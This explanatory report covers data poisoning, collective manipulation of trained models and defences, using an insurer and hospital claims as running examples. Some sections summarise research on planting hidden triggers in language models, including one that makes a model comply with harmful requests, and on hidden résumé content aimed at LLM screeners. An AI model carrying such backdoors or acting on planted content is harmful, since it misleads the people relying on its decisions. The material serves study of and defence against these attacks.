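A hospital controls what it writes in its notes, but the insurer decides whether to accept the claim. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues also analyse collectives in this position, which can't change labels and add the signal only to records that already have the target label. Their success depends on *p*, the lowest probability of the target label for any kind of ordinary record. With *ε* at 0, the guarantee is 1 − *ξ*(1 − *p*)/(*pα*). If *p* is 10% and the signal is as rare as before, a 90% guarantee requires the collective to control about 9% of the data instead of 1%. An operator that sets the labels itself is therefore much harder to influence, provided it doesn't copy them from its own past decisions.

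A collective may instead want the model to ignore a factor it considers unfair, such as a patient's postcode. Members then give each of their records the label that would be most likely if the postcode were unknown. This usually takes far more people than planting a signal, because a planted signal can be a pattern that almost nobody else uses, while erasing a real association means outweighing everyone whose data support it. If knowing the postcode changes the label probabilities by 5 percentage points on average, the theorem requires the collective to control half of all records to guarantee 90% success.

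### The résumé experiments

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, in more than 2,000 training runs. They trained a language model to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills and planted a rare formatting symbol in some of the training résumés. When they also changed the labels on those résumés to a target label, the model consistently assigned that label to résumés with the symbol once the collective controlled well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

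When they didn't change the labels, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset. The model then reliably included the target among its predicted skills, but didn't reliably rank it first. Replacing a small fraction of the labels with random ones made this method much more effective, as the theory predicts, because every kind of résumé then has some chance of carrying the target label. The effect of random labels is a concern for public agencies whose labels come from inspectors who often disagree.

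### The playlist experiment

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, asked whether fans could promote a new song by adding it to their own playlists. They used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to its users. The model recommends songs to follow the first few in a playlist. They trained it on a public set of one million Spotify playlists, holding out 20,000 for validation and testing.

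The simulated collectives controlled between 10 and 20,000 randomly chosen playlists. Each member added the same song once and changed nothing else. The researchers then gave the trained model the start of each test playlist and counted how often it recommended the song. They define amplification as the share of test playlists that get the recommendation divided by the share of training playlists that the collective altered. An amplification of 1 means the song's exposure is proportional to the collective's size.

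| Where members put the song | 0.02% of playlists | 0.1% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same early position in every playlist | 0 | 0.02 at most | 0.07 at most |
| A random position | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Directly after the playlist's least popular song | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

The model recommends only the songs it ranks highest, so a song with slightly better odds everywhere may never be recommended. There is little competition to follow an obscure song, so one or two playlists may be enough to reach the top. A rare signal gives the same advantage in the theory. The highest amplification was about 25, for a collective with 0.025% of the playlists. The song got 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data.

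These effects are large for the size of the group but small in absolute terms. An amplification of 22.8 for 0.02% of playlists means the model recommended the song for about one test playlist in 220. Larger collectives did better by placing the song just before popular songs. A collective with 2% of the playlists achieved an amplification of about 10 this way, so the model recommended the song for roughly a fifth of test playlists.

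To find the least popular songs, members need to know how common each song is in the training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner substituted stream counts collected from Spotify's website in 2024, although the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. Using these counts, a collective with 1% of the playlists still got over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, so keeping the training data secret would have protected the model only slightly.

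The recommendations hardly got worse for other listeners, and no particular artist lost out. That makes the method more defensible but also harder to notice, because an operator that monitors only overall accuracy would see little change. The experiment didn't include real fans or any attempt by the platform to protect itself. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that one person with many playlists, or an artist who is already famous, could use the same method.

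### Free riders, mistakes and rival groups

A real collective has to persuade people to join. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues adapt a classic economic model in which joining costs *c* and outsiders get a fraction *γ* of the benefit anyway. Joining is worthwhile only if the collective's success, *S*(*α*), exceeds *c*/(1 − *γ*). If full success is worth 1, joining costs 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, nobody has a reason to join until the collective's success exceeds 40%. Somebody may therefore have to pay the first members. A hospital chain avoids this problem because its head office can instruct its hospitals to take part.

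Karan and colleagues extended the bound to collectives whose members make mistakes, where a share *α*<sub>1</sub> of the population follows the plan and a share *α*<sub>2</sub> does something else. The extra loss is proportional to *α*<sub>2</sub>/*α*<sub>1</sub>, to how often the mistaken records carry the intended signal, and to how strongly those records link the signal to another label. If 40% of a 1% collective gets the plan wrong by using a completely different signal, and the intended signal is as rare as before, the guarantee falls only from 90% to about 84%. If they instead use the right signal with the same wrong label, it falls to about 17%. Infiltrators who did this deliberately would do the same damage.

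Karan and colleagues then repeated the résumé experiment with some members of the collective making mistakes. A collective with 0.5% of the data succeeded almost every time when everyone followed the plan, but its success rate fell below 60% when many members used the wrong symbol and a random label. Using the wrong symbol with the right label did much less harm. A collective with 0.25% of the data and 10% of members making mistakes succeeded more often than one twice as large with 40% making mistakes. A small, disciplined organisation may therefore be a greater risk to an operator than a large, loosely organised public campaign.

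Several groups may also act on the same model. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) studied this in simulations. In Karan and colleagues' summary of the results, two groups that used the same signal for different labels both did much worse. This happened in one case even when they used different symbols, perhaps because the model treated the symbols as similar. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) derived a bound with a penalty that grows with the overlap between signals and with the size of the groups that want other labels.

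*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to finite datasets and finds that collectives of equal size can help each other, have no effect on each other or cancel each other out. In the running example, two collectives with 0.5% of the data each count as one 1% collective with a 90% guarantee if they plant the same signal for the same label. If their signals never overlap, each has a guarantee of about 80%. If they plant the same signal for opposite labels, neither has any guarantee.

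They also calculated the bounds for four collectives that together held 40% of 500,000 simulated records. For groups of similar size, guaranteed success averaged 0.97 when they wanted the same label and was close to zero when they wanted different ones. They checked the bounds against models trained on synthetic records and US census data, with two collectives together holding 30% of the data. Gradient-boosted trees, a common type of classifier, met or exceeded the bound in all 60 comparisons. Logistic regression fell short in two of 60, where the model was too simple to fit the data well. In nearly a third of the configurations, the bound guaranteed no success at all, so any result would have met it.

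Hospitals that all want their claims accepted have reason to cooperate, but those competing for shares of a fixed budget have more reason to work against each other.

### Operators that filter data or retrain rarely

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues assume that the operator trains on every record it receives. An operator could instead remove suspicious records, but how much this helps depends on which ones it removes. In the one-million-record example, a filter that deletes 90% of the collective's records and no honest ones leaves 1,000 of the collective's records and 990 honest records with the signal, and the guarantee falls from 90% to 1%. A filter that deletes 90% of all records with the signal, honest or not, leaves 1,000 and 99, and the guarantee stays at 90%. To weaken the guarantee, the operator must either distinguish the collective's records from honest ones or remove the signal completely.

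In this example, the share of records that contain the rare signal phrase rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. An operator that tracked that phrase would notice the jump, but clinical notes contain a very large number of phrases. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner leave protective measures by the platform to future work, so their results apply to an operator that takes no such measures.

The theory also assumes that the firm trains on the altered data soon enough to matter. Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026), in *Test-Time Collective Action*, point out that users rarely control whether it does. They cite Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who noted that an operator can train on data it collected before anyone discovered the attack, or wait for a more robust model. Pooling several years of data also dilutes the collective's share. If an insurer trains on five years of claims, with the same number in each year, and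 the collective altered 1% of claims in only one of them, its share is 0.2% and its guarantee is about 50%. But old claims may not reflect current treatments.

Other changes to training can weaken a collective. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model. Battiloro and colleagues report that differential privacy can reduce a collective's success. Stopping training early had a similar effect in both the résumé and playlist experiments, though it may also make the operator's model less accurate.

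Coordinated groups can manipulate even a model that is never retrained. Bhange and colleagues simulated users who pooled their queries to a fixed image classifier, trained an imitation of it, and used the imitation to find small image changes that corrected the classifier's errors. Users working separately needed up to 308 times as many queries in total to reach similar accuracy. This is evasion rather than poisoning, because the users change the inputs to a finished model.

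### Estimates that don't reward a lie

An operator can also choose an estimation method under which honest reporting is each source's best option. Defences such as partitioned training instead try to tolerate bad data after it arrives. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) gives the example of the fashion chain Zara, which predicted demand partly from store managers' requests. The managers' pay depended on sales in their own stores, and they often asked for more stock than they needed.

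In the basic model, each source knows one true value, reports a value that may be false, and wants the estimate to be as close as possible to its true value. A method of computing the estimate is strategyproof if no source can get a better result by lying, whatever the others report. It is group strategyproof if no coalition can lie in a way that helps at least one member without hurting any other.

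Suppose five hospitals have true costs of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 for a procedure, and an insurer uses their reports to set a common estimate. If they all report truthfully, the mean and the median are both 14. The last hospital wants the estimate to be closer to its own cost of 18. If it reports 38, the mean rises to exactly 18, but the median stays at 14. It can move the median only by reporting less than 14, which would lower an estimate it already considers too low.

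The median is also group strategyproof. The hospitals with costs of 16 and 18 can't raise it by inflating their reports together, because both costs are already above it. They would need help from a hospital with a cost of 14 or less, and the higher estimate would be further from that hospital's own cost.

Dekel and colleagues extended this to regression, in which the estimate varies with known facts such as a hospital's size. They proved that regression is group strategyproof if it minimises the sum of absolute errors, as the median does, and uses a suitable rule for ties. Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, so a report has more influence the further it is from the fitted line, which rewards exaggeration. They proved that under squared error, and a wide class of similar measures, some source can sometimes gain by lying unless the model is flexible enough to fit every report exactly.

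*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) shows that the guarantee still holds if the operator gives sources different fixed weights or adds a standard penalty for complex models. It also presents a new family of group strategyproof methods for any number of variables. But small changes can break the guarantee. With a single common estimate, an insurer could safely use the 40th percentile instead of the median, but the paper gives an example in which the regression version of the 40th percentile rewards lying.

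These methods lose some accuracy. Chen and colleagues proved that every strategyproof method has, on some data, a total squared error at least twice the minimum. For example, if two hospitals have costs of 10 and 12, the mean of 11 gives a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. A median has to be one of the two reports, which gives 0 + 4 = 4. The loss can matter more when costs are skewed. If the fifth hospital really does spend 48 because it treats the most serious cases, the five hospitals need 100 in total, but paying each the median provides only 70.

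### When every source wants a higher figure

The guarantee depends on what the sources want. A store manager wants an estimate fairly close to the truth, because having too much stock is a problem. A hospital whose costs are 14, by contrast, would welcome a payment of 48. If it reports 48, the five reports become 10, 12, 16, 18 and 48, and the median rises from 14 to 16. If the hospital with costs of 12 also reports 48, the median rises to 18. If a third hospital does the same, the median can reach 48, because three of the five reports are now false.

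The hospitals don't need to make such extreme claims either. If all five overstate their costs by 20%, the median rises by 20%, just as the mean does. The median limits the effect of a few false reports, but not of an exaggeration that everyone shares. Insurers and benefit agencies often deal with sources that all want more money, so for them the median is mainly useful against isolated liars.

Payments could change sources' incentives. Dekel and colleagues analyse a scheme in which each source's payment depends on how well the estimate suits the others, which aligns its interest with the group's. With enough data, a source acting alone can gain almost nothing by lying, even if it controls many records. A coalition can still profit, because its members can influence each other's payments. The scheme also measures a source's interest by how accurate the estimate is on its own data, so it too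 does not cover a hospital that simply wants more money.

The regression guarantees also assume that sources can falsify only the value being predicted and that everything else is public. In the claims model, hospitals write the diagnosis codes that the insurer predicts from, so this assumption fails too.

A median over all claims would limit a 1% collective, but a detailed model makes separate predictions for many small groups of similar records. With two possible labels, the classifier in Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues' theorem already works like a median, because it predicts the majority label for each kind of record. The 1% collective succeeds because most records with its signal are its own. Similarly, if only three hospitals perform a rare operation, any two of them can set its median cost.

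## Laboratory tests of data poisoning and its defences

Security researchers test data poisoning by altering part of a training set, training a model on it and comparing that model with one trained on clean data. In these tests, a few false records are often enough to change one chosen decision or plant a hidden trigger, but reducing a model's overall accuracy usually requires altering a noticeable share of the data. Defences either fail to stop some attacks or make the model less accurate, and the best guarantees hold only against a small number of false records.

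### Types of poisoning

Some poisoning attacks make the model worse at everything. Targeted attacks change its decision in one case or one kind of case. Others plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, so that the model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular word or pattern.

Poisoning attacks also differ in what the attacker controls. A dishonest inspector may control only the labels. A hospital writes most of each claim record, but the insurer decides the label. Someone who publishes web pages controls documents that a language model may later be trained on.

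Poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy is the easiest kind to notice. In tests on images of handwritten digits, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that falsifying 20% of the labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model, by about 7 percentage points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one point. Few affected groups would want this kind of damage. A hospital gains nothing from a claims model that makes random errors, though a firm that wants regulators to abandon a model might.

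Targeted attacks can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested a model that identifies vehicles by their sound. Falsifying 48 labels, or 0.5% of the training set, made it classify about 96% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so getting every truck wrong could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points. Similarly, if 1% of an insurer's claims involve malnutrition, a model that misjudges all of those claims loses at most one point of accuracy.

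Overall accuracy is even less useful against a hidden trigger, because ordinary test cases don't contain it. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore measures success separately on cases with and without the trigger, which an overseer can't do without knowing the trigger.

### The 250-document study

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that planting a trigger in a language model depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

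The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, a standard ratio. The other 36, which were all of the two smallest sizes, received half or double that amount per parameter. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each combination three times with different random settings.

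The researchers measured the effect by scoring how unpredictable each model's text was with and without the trigger, using a standard measure. A rise of 50 in the score meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the score rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

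The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Here the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

### Why gibberish is weak evidence about biased decisions

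Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during the initial training. But gibberish is probably easier to plant than a biased decision, because almost no honest document contains the trigger, so little in the training data contradicts the poisoned documents. The collective action bound favours rare signals for the same reason.

A group that wanted a model to undervalue claims from one region would have to outweigh the honest claims from that region, which are more numerous in a larger dataset. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a rare phrase could trigger a favourable decision, but weak evidence that 250 documents could bias a model against everyone with a common characteristic.

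Gibberish is also obvious. An official who sees it knows that something has gone wrong, whereas a wrongly accepted claim looks like any other.

Developers also normally train a language model further before anyone uses it for decisions. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers survive realistic versions of this training. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which triggers persisted through later safety training, but those researchers had not planted the triggers during initial training.

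Some smaller tests produced results closer to biased decisions. *Be Kind, Rewrite* cites one in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the rate of negative responses from 0% to 40%. Souly and colleagues cite another, by Wan and colleagues, in which about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples made a model treat chosen words or phrases as negative. If a regulator used such a model to sort complaints and the chosen phrase was a company's name, the bias might be hard to notice.

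### Medical misinformation in training data

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study by Alber, Yang and colleagues, who planted false medical information in a popular training dataset for language models. The attack needs no trigger, so it can affect people who ask ordinary questions.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% when researchers replaced as little as 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would have had no warning. But the increase is modest, and the study measured harmful text rather than decisions about treatment or payment.

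The team also proposed a screen that compares a model's output with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so these figures imply that about one alarm in five was false. The proportion could be much higher in ordinary use, because most medical answers are harmless. If half of the test passages were harmful, the screen wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that error rate, if only one answer in 100 were harmful, about 96% of alarms would be false.

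NYU Langone, the health system behind the study, attributes the vulnerability to unverified data from the internet. Anyone who can publish a web page that a developer later collects therefore has some access to the training data. A company that sells an unproven treatment would also have a motive to corrupt it.

### Tests on credit, hospital and hiring data

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026), the most relevant recent test, studied models that read a table of past cases each time they make a decision. Because these models don't need retraining for each new task, a false record can affect the next decision, and the attacker can then delete it. The attacker needs permission to write to the table and must know the details of the case to be decided, but doesn't need access to the model. The attacker could be, for example, a bank employee who is applying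 for a loan.

Alparslan replaced one to five records with false ones aimed at a single case, in data tables of at most 2,400 records. The test covered 30 public datasets and two models, TabICL and TabPFN. The results table gives the percentage of originally correct decisions that became wrong, with the TabICL figure first.

| Data | One false record | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 3% / 15% | 90% / 73% | 100% / 100% |
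| Card fraud | 55% / 63% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Company bankruptcy | 65% / 70% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Mammography | 20% / 29% | 86% / 84% | 86% / 87% |
| Average of all 30 datasets | 53% / 65% | 94% / 97% | 99% / 99% |

Performance on other cases barely changed. When Alparslan added the same records with correct labels, almost no decisions became wrong, so the false labels caused the effect.

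In conventional models trained on the same poisoned tables, one false record changed about 99% of a random forest's decisions but only 2% of those made by logistic regression. The random forest was, however, more robust to general damage. A likely reason is that a random forest relies heavily on similar cases, while logistic regression fits one set of weights to everyone. Evidence that a vendor's model tolerates random errors therefore does not show that it can resist a targeted attack.

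Poisoned data can also make credit models unfair. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) added false records that widened the gap between men's and women's chances of a favourable prediction. They used German credit data, drug-use data and records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. With logistic regression on the credit data, the gap grew by 78 percentage points. However, in the main comparison they added as many false records as there were original ones (800 in the credit data), and accuracy fell by 23.5 points. It fell by at least 18 points in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model. A lender would probably notice such a drop, and few outsiders could double its training set.

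The people best placed to poison a credit model are those who record whether borrowers repaid. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes how swapping the "defaulted" and "repaid" labels on selected borrower profiles could lead a model to approve risky loans or refuse good borrowers. A loan broker paid for each approved application would benefit if the model approved risky loans, but would usually need help from someone inside the bank to change the labels.

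In medicine, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes hidden triggers in four language models that predict from clinical notes whether a patient will die in hospital. The method changes the training procedure, so the attacker would have to be the vendor or someone working there. Ordinary hospital staff have access to the records rather than the training procedure. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators as having this access. Possible motives include money, damage to a rival and hostility to a group of patients.

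Abtahi and colleagues describe eight hypothetical attack scenarios. In one, an insider alters old transplant records so that a model favours certain centres, though they rate their confidence in this scenario as low. They also argue that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health-care models whatever the size of the dataset. They imagine 250 images causing a model to miss cancers in particular demographic groups. This example goes well beyond the evidence from the 250-document study, because a demographic group is not a rare trigger and accurate records of its members would counteract the false ones.

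*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tested evasion rather than data poisoning in hiring. It examined whether applicants could mislead language models that screen résumés by adding content that human reviewers don't see. Applicants have an obvious motive to do this and full control of their résumés.

### Provenance checks

A provenance check establishes where each training record came from. The operator logs who supplied the record, when, and who has changed it since. Before training, a program verifies this history and rejects records with no known source or with unexplained changes. If a contributor later turns out to have cheated, the operator can find and remove all of that contributor's records, then retrain the model.

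Official security guidance recommends such checks along with limits on who can write to the data. For models that read past cases when making a decision, Alparslan also recommends keeping a copy of the records behind each decision, so that deleting a false record doesn't destroy the evidence. This may deter employees who know investigators could trace a false record to them.

The main weakness of provenance checks is that a genuine source can supply false information. A malnutrition code that a hospital entered and signed has perfect provenance even if the patient was never malnourished. The checks are most useful against outsiders, and against insiders who change records after others have submitted them.

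Defences that discard records without a good history don't affect accuracy if every honest record has one. Otherwise, the loss of accuracy depends on which honest records the operator discards. For example, an insurer that left claims from small rural hospitals out of its training data because the hospitals kept poor records might end up with a model that works badly for rural patients.

Overseers sometimes receive a finished model without its training data, so they can't check where the data came from. *ToxScreen* (2026) presents a benchmark for this situation and uses it to evaluate four methods of finding a hidden trigger from the model alone. According to the paper, no one had previously investigated defences under these conditions.

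### Outlier filtering

An outlier filter removes records that don't resemble the others. In a simple version, the operator calculates the average record for each label, removes the records furthest from their label's average and trains the model on the rest. Other versions screen for unusual words or for records that the model fits poorly.

These filters work only if false records look unusual. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that attackers can place false records close to one another or design them to avoid detection. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found that several older attacks failed against common filters, then developed three that got past the filters. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%.

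Filtering can also reduce accuracy, because some unusual records are genuine. In tests on medical text, *SCOUT* (2025) compared five defences that look for suspicious words or examples. Without a defence, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on each of three language models. With a defence, it succeeded between 22% and 93% of the time. The defences' effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of about 1 percentage point to a loss of nearly 6. The paper's own method reduced accuracy by at most 2 points, but the attack still succeeded 25% to 44% of the time.

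A filter designed for one known attack can do better. Alparslan checked whether any stored record duplicated the case being decided. This caught every false record in the experiment and raised a false alarm for 2% of ordinary cases. The filter doesn't change the model's accuracy, but staff have to examine the alarms. The test used the most obvious kind of false record, and Alparslan notes that the check would miss a record that only resembled the case.

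### Robust training

Robust training keeps suspicious records but limits their influence. A model usually learns through small adjustments, each of which makes it fit a batch of records slightly better. One method caps the size of these adjustments, so a few extreme records can't change the model much. Another trains models on many randomly altered versions of the data and uses their consensus, so a few false labels make little difference among the random changes.

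The second method can provide a mathematical guarantee, but it greatly reduces accuracy. Rosenfeld and colleagues used it in 2020 to protect simple models against false labels. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, report that its accuracy on handwritten digits was below 60%, while good ordinary models exceed 99%. It also could not guarantee a correct answer for most images if an attacker changed 200 of the 60,000 labels.

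A cap on adjustments limits how far each step can move the model, but thousands of unremarkable false records can still add up to a large change. A hospital chain, for example, could do this by adding one plausible code to many claims.

### Training many models and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi's method divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each record's content alone determines its part, so adding other records can't move it. A new false record therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote.

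Suppose an insurer trains 251 models, and 161 vote to accept a claim while 90 vote to reject it. In the worst case, each false record turns one "accept" into a "reject". After 35 such changes the vote is 126 to 125 and the insurer still accepts the claim, but a 36th reverses the decision. The insurer can therefore be certain that adding 35 records, or deleting 35, did not change the result, whatever those records contained.

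The guarantee is weaker for altered records. Changing a record's content may move it to another part of the data, which affects both the model that loses it and the one that gains it. With a margin of 161 to 90, the guarantee therefore covers only 17 altered records.

Close votes have even less protection. A vote of 130 to 121 is guaranteed to hold against up to four added records, and a small manipulation is most useful to a hospital when a claim is borderline. The guarantee also covers only whether added records can change the decision, which may already be wrong.

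The method loses accuracy because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on images, splitting the data into different numbers of parts. In the table, the tolerated attack is the largest for which at least half of the test images are guaranteed to get the correct answer.

| Task | Parts | Tolerated attack | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 added or deleted records | 95.9% |
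| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 added or deleted records | 93.4% |
| Photographs | 50 | 9 added or deleted records | 70.2% |
| Photographs | 250 | 5 added or deleted records | 55.7% |
| Photographs, false labels only | 250 | 124 changed labels | 90.3% |
| Photographs, false labels only | 1,000 | 392 changed labels | 89.0% |

A similar network trained on all the photographs gets roughly 90% right, so the general defence lowers accuracy by about 20 points with 50 parts and 35 with 250. Using more parts can also reduce protection, because the individual models become too inaccurate to agree. The last two rows come from a version that assumes only the labels may be false, so every model can learn from all the images without their labels. That version could suit an agency worried about dishonest inspectors, but not an insurer whose hospitals write the records, since they could falsify more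 than the labels.

The guarantee also covers hidden triggers, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work without poisoned training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each record to train several models. Much larger gains may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture holds, voting methods that learn efficiently from small datasets are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

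Abtahi and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a less formal way to use disagreement between models. Hospitals would compare models from different vendors or years, and staff would investigate where the models disagree.

### When one contributor supplies thousands of records

Suppose the insurer has a million claims, 10,000 of them from a hospital chain. If the claims are divided into 251 parts, each part contains about 4,000 claims, including about 40 from the chain. The chain can therefore influence all 251 models, and a guarantee that covers 35 records does not apply.

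Splitting the data doesn't dilute the chain's influence either, because the chain still supplies about 1% of each part, just as it supplied 1% of the full dataset. If that share is enough to plant a rare signal in one large model, it may well be enough to plant it in most of the small ones, and therefore to decide their majority vote. The guarantee can cover at most half as many added records as there are models, so covering 10,000 records would require at least 20,000 models, each trained on 50 claims or fewer.

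The insurer could instead split the data by contributor, putting all of a chain's claims in the same part. Levine and Feizi's argument then applies to contributors instead of records. A chain can affect only one model and one vote, whatever it does to its claims. With a vote of 161 to 90, up to 35 contributors could falsify everything they submit without changing the decision. Altering a record no longer counts as two changes, because the record stays in its contributor's part.

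This guarantee depends on knowing who the contributors are. A chain of 40 hospitals that bill under separate names would count as 40 contributors and could overturn the vote. The insurer would have to group hospitals by ownership, keep the groups fixed, and verify the source of each claim so that one hospital couldn't submit claims under another's name. Independent hospitals could still collude, and a vote offers no protection if most hospitals exaggerate in the same way.

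Accuracy would probably fall further than with a random split. Each model would learn from only a few hospitals, whose patients may differ from those elsewhere, and a chain with a fifth of all claims would still get only one vote. If only one chain performs a rare operation, the other 250 models would have no examples of it in their training data, so their predictions about it would be guesses.

The vendor can avoid the defence altogether if it assigns the records, trains the models and counts the votes.

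## Field evidence on gaming and false reporting

Researchers have found gaming and false reporting in several systems where money or officials' careers were at stake. The closest test of the formal models took place in Kenya. Publishing a standard machine-learning rule there raised its error by 23%, and switching to a strategy-robust rule when publishing cut that increase to 9.3%. The evidence from Colombia, the United States and China comes mostly from administrative records and shows manipulation by officials, insurers and health-care providers more than by ordinary applicants. The systems in those three countries used simple scores, a published formula or plain measurements instead of machine learning.

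| Setting | Who changed the data | What the system used |
|---|---|---|
| Phone experiment in Kenya | Phone owners, at the researchers' invitation | Machine learning: weighted sums fitted to phone data |
| Poverty scores in Colombia | Mainly local officials | Simple score: fixed weights on survey answers |
| Medicare Advantage | Insurers and health-care providers | Published payment formula based on diagnoses |
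| Air monitoring in China | Local officials | Direct measurement, with no prediction |

### The phone experiment in Kenya

Digital lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps, which collect data on how applicants use their phones. A model turns this data into a credit score. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan around the time of the experiment in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025). Some borrowers have learned to exploit these scores. The paper recounts a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approval patterns for several months, then took $30,000 in one day.

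Financial regulations prevented the three economists from making real loans, so they built an app that paid people according to how they used their phones. Working with the Busara Center, a research centre in Nairobi, they enrolled 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. The app ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, the apps people opened and the battery level.

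Each Wednesday, participants who opted in saw a new challenge, which the researchers had assigned at random. They received their earnings by mobile money a week later. A Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent. The most anyone could earn from a challenge was 250 shillings at first, and 1,000 shillings (about $10) from late October 2019, when the research budget grew. There were three kinds of week:

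- In control weeks, pay did not depend on phone use, so the app recorded people's natural behaviour.
- In simple challenges, pay depended on one behaviour. One challenge offered 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers varied the rate at random, and sometimes deducted money for each action instead.
- In complex challenges, which came last, pay depended on a prediction about the person. One offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone whose phone use looked like that of a high earner.

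### Which behaviours were cheap to change

The researchers used the control weeks and simple challenges to estimate the cost of gaming each behaviour, which most formal models assume. They used the linear model with quadratic costs, in which a payment of *p* per action adds *p*/*c* actions, where *c* is the cost parameter. For example, if people send 50 texts in an ordinary week and 80 in a week that pays one cent per text, the payment has added 30 texts, so *c* is 1/30. Because the researchers assigned the payments at random, they could attribute the extra actions to the money.

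The last column of the table converts their estimates into responses by a participant without advanced technical skills.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost *c* | Extra actions a week for each US cent offered |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
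| A call with someone not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Adding a second to the average call | 3.1 million | Almost none |

Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls were easier to change than incoming ones, which somebody else has to make. Averages and measures of variation were harder to change than simple counts. The method's cost estimate rises towards infinity when the data show little response, so the enormous number in the last row means only that the researchers could barely detect any change.

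The individual estimates are imprecise. In a simpler analysis, each cent offered per text added 24.5 texts, with a standard error of 16.1, so that result alone could be due to chance. But the responses to the payments, taken together, were very unlikely to be due to chance.

Paying people for one behaviour sometimes changed another. When the researchers paid people for missed incoming calls, they also sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring. Most of these side effects were too uncertain to use, so the final model omits them.

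Differences between people matter more for accuracy, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. People who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming about 9% easier than others did. When the estimate includes differences that no survey question captured, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### The measured cost of disclosure

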